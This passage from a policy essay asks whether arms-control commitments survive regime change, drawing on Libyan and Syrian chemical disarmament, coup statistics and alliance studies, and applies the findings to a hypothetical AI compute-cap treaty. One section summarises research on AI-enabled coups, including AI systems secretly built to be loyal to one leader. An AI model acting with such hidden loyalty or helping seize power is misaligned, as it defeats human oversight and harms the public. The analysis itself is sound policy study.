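| Sulphur mustard, a liquid that blisters skin and lungs | 24.7 tonnes | Libya destroyed just over half by February 2011 and the rest by May 2013 |
| Precursors | About 1,390 tonnes | Libya destroyed about 40 percent by February 2011, and the last 500 tonnes or so left by sea in August 2016 |
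| Mustard-filled shells and bombs that Gaddafi had not declared | More than 500 | The new authorities declared them in November 2011 and destroyed them by January 2014 |

Libya began destroying the mustard only in October 2010, at Ruwagha in the desert south of Sirte. The work stopped in February 2011 when a heating unit broke down, days before the uprising began. The OPCW's inspectors left the country, and United Nations sanctions on Gaddafi's government then prolonged the stoppage by holding up the replacement part.

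Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October 2011. When inspectors returned to Ruwagha in November, they found the remaining declared mustard and precursors still there. That same month the National Transitional Council, the rebels' interim government, told the OPCW that it had found chemical weapons missing from Gaddafi's declaration. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed that these were mustard munitions, mostly artillery shells. They held roughly a tonne and a half of mustard, a small part of Libya's total but the only part that soldiers could have fired immediately. Militias had been emptying the country's arsenals for most of a year while inspectors did not know that the shells existed.

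Libya missed its deadline. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's director-general from July 2010, recalls that the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed at most fifteen years for destruction, that this period ended in 2012, and that there was no legal basis for extending it. After long debates, the members let countries with large stockpiles continue destroying them under closer reporting requirements. Libya finished destroying its mustard agent with equipment and money from the United States, Canada and Germany. Some of the American support came from the Nunn-Lugar programme, which had earlier paid to dismantle Soviet weapons.

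By 2016 only the precursors were left, and keeping them at Ruwagha had become unsafe. The tanks there were corroding, Libya had had rival governments since 2014, and Islamic State held Sirte. The government in Tripoli asked for help. The convention forbids states from transferring chemical weapons to anyone, so the Security Council passed resolution 2298 on 22 July 2016 to authorise the transfer. Libyans moved the chemicals to the port of Misrata, where a Danish ship loaded about 500 tonnes on 27 August to take to Germany. A state-owned plant at Munster finished destroying them in November 2017.

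Disarmament in Libya took nearly fourteen years and continued through a revolution and the start of a second civil war. The removal in 2016 required a request from one Libyan government and cooperation from the militia holding one port. The rival governments did not have to agree, because the OPCW dealt with Tripoli and nobody in the east had a strong reason to object. A depot of AI chips would be much harder to get out of a divided country, since each side would want to keep them.

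Gaddafi's fate also affected how other rulers thought about disarming. In March 2011, as Western aircraft bombed his forces, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. The talks had dealt with weapons, not with protecting Gaddafi from a revolt eight years later, but a ruler afraid of being overthrown was unlikely to ignore what happened to him. Gaddafi's overthrow led to a fuller declaration from Libya, but it probably also made the next such deal harder to reach.

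### What Syria gave up under Assad

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Obama threatened airstrikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, it did so under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid the strikes. On 27 September the OPCW's council and the UN Security Council, in resolution 2118, set out how Syria should disarm.

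Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried nearly all of it out of the port of Latakia during the civil war, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014. An American vessel neutralised some 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean, and plants in four countries destroyed the rest by January 2016. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production plants.

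Within weeks of the last shipment, Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria, including several army bases. Other things went wrong afterwards, but neither Islamic State in 2014 nor anyone else when the government fell in 2024 could seize the chemicals that had been shipped out.

Syria's declaration was false. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), Assad's government amended it 20 times, each time admitting to something it had left out. al-bab (2020), a blog on Arab politics, gives the example of al-Sayed, an underground site near Homs, where Syria said it had planned to mix sarin but had never finished building the plant. Inspectors then found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil. Syrian officials offered several explanations, but the inspectors thought none of them scientifically plausible. By 2024 the OPCW had listed 26 such problems with the declaration and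 resolved seven.

Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. Sarin killed civilians at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, as did chlorine at Douma a year later. The convention lets states keep chlorine for its many ordinary uses but bans its use as a weapon. An OPCW team set up to identify attackers reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks around Lataminah in March 2017, using sarin in two and dropping chlorine on a hospital in the third.

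The fullest account of the penalty is *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by SNHR's director, Fadel Abdulghany. It explains that in July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind those attacks, disclose everything else it still had, and settle the open questions about its first declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states took away its right to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the organisation. No member had lost its rights before, according to Newsday.

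After losing its vote in The Hague, Syria remained a party to the convention and still had to declare its chemical weapons, admit inspectors and destroy its stocks. The loss was a mild punishment for a government that had gassed its own citizens, and it brought no visible change in Assad's conduct. It became important after he had gone, because Syria still wanted its vote back.

### The file after Assad's fall

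Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. The strongest rebel group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. The OPCW's council held a special meeting within days. According to OPCW (2024), its director-general, Fernando Arias, told members that the declared weapons had been destroyed abroad, that 19 questions about Syria's declaration remained unresolved, and that the country might still hold significant undeclared amounts.

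HTS was not a government that week, and treaties bind states. But resolution 2118 covers every party in Syria. Speaking for Britain, True made this point in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council* and noted HTS's promise to protect chemical sites. A similarly worded Security Council resolution would also cover the provincial governor in the year-four example, who holds the largest cluster of chips but is not a party to the agreement. The Security Council could hardly pass one against a faction in the United States or China, though, if whoever held that country's seat vetoed it.

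*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Israeli aircraft bombed suspected chemical sites in the days after Assad fell, and that Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from "radicals". Mohamad Katoub, Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW, says the strikes have made the remnants harder to trace, and he doubts that Syria will ever manage a completely accurate declaration. A power that feared what a new junta might do with a data centre would be similarly tempted to bomb it, which would destroy the logs along with the chips.

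At first Syria had no functioning delegation in The Hague, so Qatar represented it, and the OPCW did not receive the monthly reports that the 2013 decisions require of Syria (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's own work continued. In February 2025 Arias met Ahmed al-Sharaa, the HTS leader who had become president, in Damascus (al-bab, *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, 2025). The next month Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, promised in The Hague to destroy any remaining chemical weapons (Newsday, *Syria's foreign minister makes landmark first visit to global chemical weapons watchdog*). Inspectors began visiting sites that same month, and in October 2025 the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in the country. Staff left on 17 March 2026 because the war between Iran and the United States and Israel had made the region too dangerous, and a new team arrived at the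 beginning of May.

In 2025, OPCW inspectors could use twelve years of samples, questions and suspect locations to tell Syria's new authorities where to look for weapons that those authorities had never seen. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) was the 152nd monthly report in a series that had continued whoever ruled Damascus. It lists 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. It also states that Syria's obligations hold "regardless of any change in government", the rule that Taft had applied to Costa Rica. Inspectors in Iran lost track of its centrifuges in 2021, so they would have much less to offer a new government in Tehran.

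Under the new government, chemists and officers who had worked on the programme gave interviews. Syria's UN ambassador said that by June 2026 the authorities had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

### What had been hidden

In early May 2026 inspectors and Syrian officials visited undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. They found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and separate stocks of chemicals and equipment. Some of the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Assad's government had repeatedly denied having any active programme after 2014, and Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the find proved the denials false (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*).

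Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. In August OPCW inspectors watched Syrian teams destroy 42 aerial bombs, which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, announced on 3 September. This was the first OPCW-verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Nakamitsu's briefing classed the work under the convention's third category, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment, so the bombs contained no chemical agent. Syria had by then reported another production site and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

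| The Syrian file | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Declared production plants destroyed | 27 of 27 |
| Declared sites | 26 (May 2026) |
| Further suspected sites | More than 100 (May 2026) |
| Open questions about the 2013 declaration | 19 of 26 (29 June 2026) |
| Newly found bombs destroyed under verification | 42 (August 2026) |
| Money available for the OPCW's work in Syria in 2026 | €15.8 million (May 2026) |

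The newest developments are less certain. In late November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the member states that earlier that month a team had identified what it believed was chemical weapons equipment, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. At the same conference a Syrian minister announced that a first "chemical missile" had been destroyed, according to the same agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Dallafior's figures, as Ibrahim gives them, include the 42 bombs but no missile.

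An earlier, more troubling episode began in August 2025, when former experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. On 10 December, the OPCW reminded Syria to leave such sites untouched. When a team arrived in late January 2026, the cylinders were gone and more than a dozen large storage containers were empty. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found pieces of metal at the scrapyard that could have come from gas cylinders, according to the OPCW's February report in the same series.

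The most likely explanation is disorder, since a government planning to keep the cylinders would probably not have let its own experts describe them. But nobody can now show what the cylinders held or who has the contents. If Assad had declared them in 2013, they would have been removed with the other 1,300 tonnes or marked with a seal and a serial number. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) cites experts who warn that other weapons may be buried or open to theft.

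Covered chips that a government had concealed would face the same risk in a revolution, and they are easier to sell than old gas cylinders. Inspectors would also have less physical evidence to examine. In Syria in 2025, they took samples from rotting buried barrels, and laboratories could still identify a warfare agent. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue, so the evidence is in the logs, the engineers' memories and the trained model. A fleeing official could carry the model away on a few drives.

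### Paying for a predecessor's violations

Because a new government inherits the old one's obligations, al-Sharaa's government also inherited the penalty imposed on Syria under Assad, and it went without a vote for 19 months. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its vote only after the director-general confirmed that it had completed everything demanded in 2020, including a full account of weapons that the new rulers had not made and could not always find.

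In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the members let the council restore Syria's rights based on progress alone and specified that the decision set no precedent. Qatar drafted the council's decision to restore them, and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). The council adopted it by consensus on 9 July 2026, while 19 of the 26 questions were still open. Abdulghany stresses that it did not affect Syria's obligations or any criminal cases.

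This was a sensible compromise, but a government that has recovered its rights has less reason to finish the tedious part of the work, and the OPCW gave up the best incentive it could offer while most suspected sites were still unvisited. An AI agreement could address this in advance by letting a new government regain suspended benefits in stages as it opened its data centres and records. Otherwise the other parties would have to improvise, as the OPCW's members did, and one hostile government might be able to block them.

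Funding was another difficulty. The convention requires a state that possesses chemical weapons to pay for destroying them, but Syria after the war lacked protective equipment, trained staff and safe roads to the sites. The work depended on voluntary contributions from other states, which were small for such a result. By May 2026, they had given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's Syrian missions, on top of more than €48 million for the original removal. The Secretariat estimated that it would need another €12.5 million for 2027.

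### Why the new rulers cooperated

Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2024 both support the claim that a change of regime can raise compliance. In each country, the old government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat and hidden part of its chemical weapons program. The new government disclosed the hidden part within weeks in Libya and after about a year and a half in Syria. No inspection or sanction had achieved as much while Gaddafi and Assad were in power.

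But both sets of new rulers badly needed foreign recognition. Libya's rebels had won with Western air support and wanted access to the billions that foreign banks had frozen under Gaddafi. When al-Sharaa came to power, the UN and the United States still listed HTS as a terrorist group. According to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, the OPCW restored Syria's vote one day after President Trump said he would remove the country from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Cooperating over chemical weapons was one of the easier ways to look respectable. Officers who seized power in a country as strong as the United States or China would need recognition far less.

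The weapons had also belonged to the new government's enemy. Assad had used sarin and chlorine on towns the opposition held, so every bomb found was evidence against him. Syria has arrested 18 people, including senior officers, over the programme, and Katoub calls destroying the remnants part of justice for the victims. Disclosure brought al-Sharaa political credit, and he gave up a few dozen old munitions whose use would have invited American airstrikes. By contrast, a hidden cluster of AI chips would be valuable to any new ruler, who could denounce the old government for cheating and still keep the chips.

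It also matters that people from outside the government won both wars. The people who had run the secret programmes lost their jobs, fled, or had reasons to talk. In a coup like the imaginary one in year four, officers from inside the state take over, and the officials who hid the chips may well be among them. Egypt's army stayed in charge through each change of ruler, which preserved the habit of complying with the treaty with Israel, but an army that had been cheating could keep cheating in the same way.

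Gaddafi and Assad had also both been violating the convention, so their successors could improve on them simply by telling the truth. A government that replaces a compliant one, as in Egypt, can at best keep complying. The fall of a signatory is therefore most likely to help an AI agreement that the signatory was secretly violating. The other parties could not count on this, because they would not know about the cheating until the government had fallen.

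## How often governments fall, and how often their commitments fall with them

Egypt, Iran, Libya and the Soviet Union have well-known treaty histories because something dramatic happened to each. Historians seldom write about juntas that kept paying their dues to a treaty body, or about countries where no government fell. The famous cases show how a commitment can survive or fail, but not how often either happens. To estimate that, political scientists have counted coups, regimes and vanished states over long periods, and a few have tallied what happened to military alliances when a member's politics changed.

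### Counting coups

The most widely used list of coups is Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They combined 14 earlier datasets and checked doubtful cases against newspaper archives. They counted illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's chief executive, and excluded rumours, rebellions, invasions and popular uprisings. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. More than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded.

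*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses a later version of the same data, counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. The world had about 160 countries on average in those years, or 12,000 country-years, so the average country had roughly a 2 percent chance of a successful coup each year. The total will change, because Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

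Few countries are close to that average. Coups tend to lead to more coups, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). Africa has had eleven successful military takeovers since 2020, eight of them in West Africa, by the Council's count. Most rich countries have had none since 1950.

The list also misses events that matter for treaties. Powell and Thyne class the August 1991 attempt as a failure because the plotters who detained Gorbachev held power for only three days. Their data therefore include a failed coup but not the Soviet collapse that followed, which was the largest upheaval in the history of arms control.

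### Regimes and states

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) counted regimes instead of coups. They define a regime by the rules, formal or not, that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By that definition, Egypt's regime survived Sadat's assassination, while Iran's ended when the shah fell. They found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The average leader lasted about seven years and the average regime about twice as long. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime.

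Failure rates varied widely by type of regime, from about 2 percent a year for monarchies to about 13 percent for military regimes. At those rates, about a quarter of the military regimes that signed a ten-year agreement would last its full term, as would more than four-fifths of the monarchies. In regimes built around a ruling party, like China's, as in monarchies, leaders fell much more often than the regime did. These figures somewhat overstate the danger of a break, because Geddes and her colleagues also count a regime as ended when its party loses an election and hands over power.

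States disappear much less often than governments fall. Fazal's *State Death* notes that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. That averages about a third of one percent a year over two centuries, but state deaths have been rare since 1945. Christopher's *State Failure in the Twentieth Century* also places most of that century's failures in its first half, particularly in Europe. Invasion and occupation caused most of the state deaths Fazal describes, whereas the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up from within.

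*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) argues that states caught between two rivals are most at risk. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is in a similar position between the United States and China.

### Large nuclear powers

None of these averages fits the countries an AI agreement would most need, which are large, rich or heavily armed. Few such states have ever existed. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons and held them for roughly 500 state-years in total. Two clear breaks in government occurred in that time. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government in October 1999, 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests.

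Two breaks in 500 years is a rate of 0.4 percent a year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. The count also depends on a judgement about what counts as a break. In October 1993 Boris Yeltsin sent tanks against Russia's parliament and then brought in a new constitution. If that was a break, the rate rises to 0.6 percent.

The records of single countries are even less conclusive. The People's Republic of China has lasted 77 years, but a government with a 1 percent yearly risk of falling would last that long almost half the time. Statistically, China's record rules out only yearly rates above about 4 percent. The United States has kept one constitution since 1789, though eleven of its states tried to leave in 1861. For these two countries, 1 percent a year is probably a cautious assumption, but nobody could show that it is wrong.

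### What happens to promises afterwards

Researchers have studied this question mainly through military alliances, because there are hundreds of them and their start and end dates are known. *Regime Change and the Restructuring of Alliances* (Siverson and Starr, 1994) examined European regime changes between 1816 and 1965. It found that states significantly rearranged their alliances after a revolution, after foreigners imposed a new regime, and after a peaceful change during a political crisis, even when shifts in the balance of power were taken into account. This doesn't show that new regimes break their promises, since a state can rearrange its alliances by adding one or letting one expire.

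In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and separated these outcomes by recording how each alliance ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A member violated it or renounced it early | 105 | 34% |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 25% |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 16% |
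| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% |
| Still running in 2001, or renewed with the same main obligations | 44 | 15% |

They then estimated how much various changes raised the yearly risk of an early end. They counted a political change when a country had moved two points since the alliance began on either of two standard 11-point scales, one rating how democratic it is and the other how autocratic. Such a change went with a 53 percent higher risk that the alliance would end early, through either violation or renegotiation. For violation alone, the estimated increase works out to 76 percent, with a margin of error from 4 percent to nearly 200 percent. A shift in a member's international power went with a larger increase in the risk of any early end, 88 percent. The published version, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances*, reached the same general conclusion.

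However, a 1997 study by the political scientist D. Scott Bennett, which divided each alliance's life into five-year periods, found no significant effect of regime change, according to Leeds and Savun. An ordinary lawful reform can also move a government two points on the scale, while one junta can replace another without changing the score. So the 76 percent figure probably understates the effect of a revolution while including many changes that were not breaks in government.

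Leeds, Mattes and Vogel used a measure closer to the question in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), which covers alliances between 1919 and 2001. They asked whether a new leader depended on different groups in society from the old one. Such changes were associated with early renunciation in countries that were not democracies, but had no effect in democracies. This suggests that an American election would endanger a commitment less than a change of ruling coalition in an autocracy, though the United States has left so many agreements since 2001 that this conclusion looks dated.

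All of these studies concern allies who promised to help each other, whereas an arms-control agreement restrains rivals. A revolution may turn an ally into an enemy and leave the alliance pointless, but two rivals usually still have a reason to limit each other's weapons after one of them changes government. Leeds and Savun also left out all alliances with more than two members and pure non-aggression pacts, which are probably the closest to arms control of the treaties they could have studied.

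Some of Leeds and Savun's findings about treaty design may carry over to AI agreements. Alliances that also covered other matters, such as trade or borders, had a 62 percent lower risk of violation, although friendlier countries may be more likely to sign broad agreements. Formal ratification made no significant difference to the risk. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were violated more often, and Leeds and Savun suspect that some of these demanded so much that they collapsed before they were fully working. A compute cap that put foreign inspectors in every large data centre would also demand a lot from its signatories.

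### A ten-year agreement in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each party to an agreement has a 1 percent chance each year of a break in government, that a third of breaks end that party's compliance, and that each party has a separate 3 percent chance each year of deliberately leaving. Two parties over ten years make 20 party-years, so the chance of no break is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of at least one break.

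| Event within ten years | Yearly chance per party | Two parties | Thirty parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one break in government | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| At least one break that ends compliance | 0.33% | 6% | 63% |
| At least one deliberate exit | 3% | 46% | Over 99% |
| Either of the last two | 3.3% | 49% | Over 99% |

With two parties, deliberate exit is a far larger danger than breaks in government, which raise the chance of failure only from 46 to 49 percent. The 49 percent is close to the 48 percent that Plan A gives for its own deal, but only by coincidence.

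The 3 percent exit rate may be too high. The alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample that had ended by 2001 lasted about 2,400 years in total, and members violated 105 of them, which comes to about 2 percent a year per member. Including the surviving alliances would lower the rate. The four main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1972 (the ABM and INF treaties, START I and New START) were in force for about 90 years in total. The United States left two early and Russia suspended its part in a third, which comes to about 1.7 percent a year per party. At that rate, the chance that at least one party exits within ten years is about 30 percent, still five times the chance of a break that ends compliance.

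The assumption that a third of breaks end compliance may also be too high. If an alliance normally had a 3 percent yearly risk of violation, a 76 percent increase would raise it to 5.3 percent. If the break came halfway through a ten-year term, the higher rate would add about 10 percentage points to the chance of a violation before the term ended. A revolution would presumably do more damage than the typical change in that sample, and a cap on AI would be more tempting to break than most alliances. But even if one break in three ended compliance, each party would need a yearly break rate of about 9 percent for breaks to be as dangerous as exits at 3 percent a year.

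With thirty parties, however, at least one government would almost certainly fall during the decade, so the drafters should expect a break. A coup in a member with a few hundred chips would be an administrative nuisance, but one in a country that makes chips could damage the whole system.

The table is based on the assumption that events are independent, but they often cluster. Coups come in waves, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months of each other in 1989. For an agreement with many parties, clustering means more decades with no breaks but also more with several at once. In a two-party agreement, the main concern is that a break on one side could lead the other to exit. A government that no longer trusted its partner's new rulers might leave before they had violated the agreement, and a historian would count that as a deliberate exit.

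### Whether AI would change the odds

Past rates are a good guide only if seizing power stays as hard as it was. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and his colleagues argue that AI will make it easier. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Powell and Thyne recount that a 1962 coup attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed because he could not win over enough of the army. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials could make such refusals matter less. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems openly loyal to a leader, systems secretly built to be loyal to someone, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models.

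About half of all coup attempts since 1950 failed. If AI removed the usual causes of failure, the number of successful coups could double without any more attempts, and better odds would probably encourage more. The Council on Foreign Relations already warns officials that AI is helping to spread propaganda and false information around coups, though that is a much smaller change.

There are reasons to doubt a large increase. Holding a capital still takes physical force, and few armies could yet leave that to machines. Governments also usually have better access to AI than the people plotting against them, and could use it to watch their own officers, which might make ordinary military coups rarer.

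The same advantage would make it easier for a sitting leader to take power unlawfully, and historical coup counts leave out such takeovers. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 cases in which a country's own chief executive seized control. Their count would also exclude a takeover by the head of an AI company, who is outside the state. The base rate for the takeovers that Davidson and his colleagues fear most is therefore close to unknown.

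Such a takeover would also be more likely than a normal coup to end a compute cap. Geddes and her colleagues found that 69 percent of rulers who governed through personal power were exiled, jailed or killed after losing office, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party regimes. A ruler expecting that fate would have an unusually strong reason to build any system that might prevent it. If AI raised the yearly chance of a break to 5 percent per party, and two-thirds of breaks ended compliance, the chance of losing a two-party agreement this way within ten years would rise from 6 percent to 49 percent. That is slightly higher than the illustrative risk of deliberate exit.

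Those higher numbers are guesses, and an effective cap would make them less likely to prove right, because it would stop both sides from training the systems a takeover would need. The cap would not cover models trained before the signing, and it would weaken as algorithms improved. The danger of an AI-enabled coup would therefore be greatest late in the agreement's term, which is also when a cheating country needs the least time to catch up in Gan's model.

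## AI commitments and draft AI treaties, 2023 to 2026

No government has fallen while bound by an agreement to limit AI, because no such agreement exists. The nearest test is the lawful handover of 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, whose administration had made several AI safety commitments in its last fifteen months. The system of government continued, so the handover shows only the more ordinary danger of a new leader who disagrees with the old one.

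### What outlasted Biden

| Commitment | Date | What happened under Trump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI safety | October 2023 | Trump revoked it on his first day | Dropped |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The Commerce Department gave it a new name and purpose in June 2025 | Renamed |
| Declarations at the Bletchley and Seoul summits | November 2023 and May 2024 | The US refused to sign the next one, in Paris | Dropped in practice |
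| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed September 2024 | The US did not ratify it | In limbo |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026 | Kept in substance |

Biden's executive order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order bound only American agencies and companies, so no foreign government had a right to its continuation, and Trump could end it with a signature.

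The US AI Safety Institute tested new models for dangerous abilities and had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine theirs. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and on keeping foreign rules off American companies, but it continued to test models. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded under a Conservative government, kept its name when Labour won the 2024 election. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

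The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's declaration. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in Britain since the Seoul summit. Both refusals followed a lawful change of government, but two cases are too few to show that the change caused them.

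The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the five that would be a binding treaty. It requires AI systems to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and does not limit AI training. The United States signed on the first day, four months before Biden left office. Because the United States had not ratified the convention, Trump inherited few obligations under it.

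A commitment's association with the old rulers was a better guide to whether it survived in Washington than it had been after the revolutions in Russia and China, where it was a poor one. The executive order cost companies little, but the Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal it. An AI agreement that one party's voters saw as a rival politician's achievement would risk being abandoned in the same way, even if it served the country's interests.

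### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment covers far more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer, because almost any operation already involves a human somewhere.

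The United States and China also pursued talks on AI under both Biden and Trump, but with a break between them. Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before he left office. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said in September that a "first" dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first within those trade talks, since the two governments had already met in Geneva.

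At Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries promised to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement contained both points, and that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

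Neither side accepted any limit on its AI development or agreed to admit inspectors or disclose training runs. It is hard to say what would count as a failure to warn. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

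It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. They were still setting up the channel. AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen summit, ten days later, described the military understanding but did not mention a meeting of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

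A hotline has a good chance of surviving regime change because it costs little and both sides benefit. The link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 outlasted the Soviet Union. The AI channel could matter most on the night of the imagined coup, when the other power would want to know who controlled the data centres. But the officers would have no duty to answer, and the September promises would not require them to report that a rebellious governor held the largest cluster.

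### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to reach a deal that year (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the planned Manchester Compact would ask countries to report incidents, allow outside safety checks and ensure that people can intervene.

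In early December the compact was still a proposal. Britain planned to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. That will be difficult because Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports.

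If all of the G20's 19 member countries joined an agreement, there would be about an 85 percent chance of a break in government in at least one of them over ten years, using an illustrative rate of 1 percent a year for each country. A statement of principles could easily survive such a break, but an agreement with inspectors would need to specify in advance how to respond to one.

### How the draft treaties would end

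Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed drafts. The If Anyone Builds It treaty and Finke's proposal differ sharply on how long an agreement should last.

| Term | If Anyone Builds It treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary circumstances |
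| The leaver's chips | Moved to approved control or permanently disabled | No rule |
| Successor states | No rule in the articles on revision or withdrawal | No rule |
| Rival governments | No rule in the articles on revision or withdrawal | No rule |
| Lost control of territory | No rule in the articles on revision or withdrawal | No rule |

Under Article XV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a government may leave if it "decides" that such events have occurred, so it judges for itself whether the condition is met. START's withdrawal clause used similar wording. The treaty's conditions for leaving are unusual. During the notice period, the departing government must remove all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under the supervision of the treaty's agency. After it leaves, other parties may still take "Protective Actions"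 if credible evidence shows that it is trying to develop superintelligence (If Anyone Builds It).

A clause that makes a state give up its chips if it leaves the treaty would deter a lawful government from leaving on impulse. But it could lead officers who had just seized power to stay in the treaty and shut out the inspectors, as Iran did with the NPT, so that they could keep the chips. The clause also works only if the agency can reach the chips, which would require the cooperation of the people guarding them.

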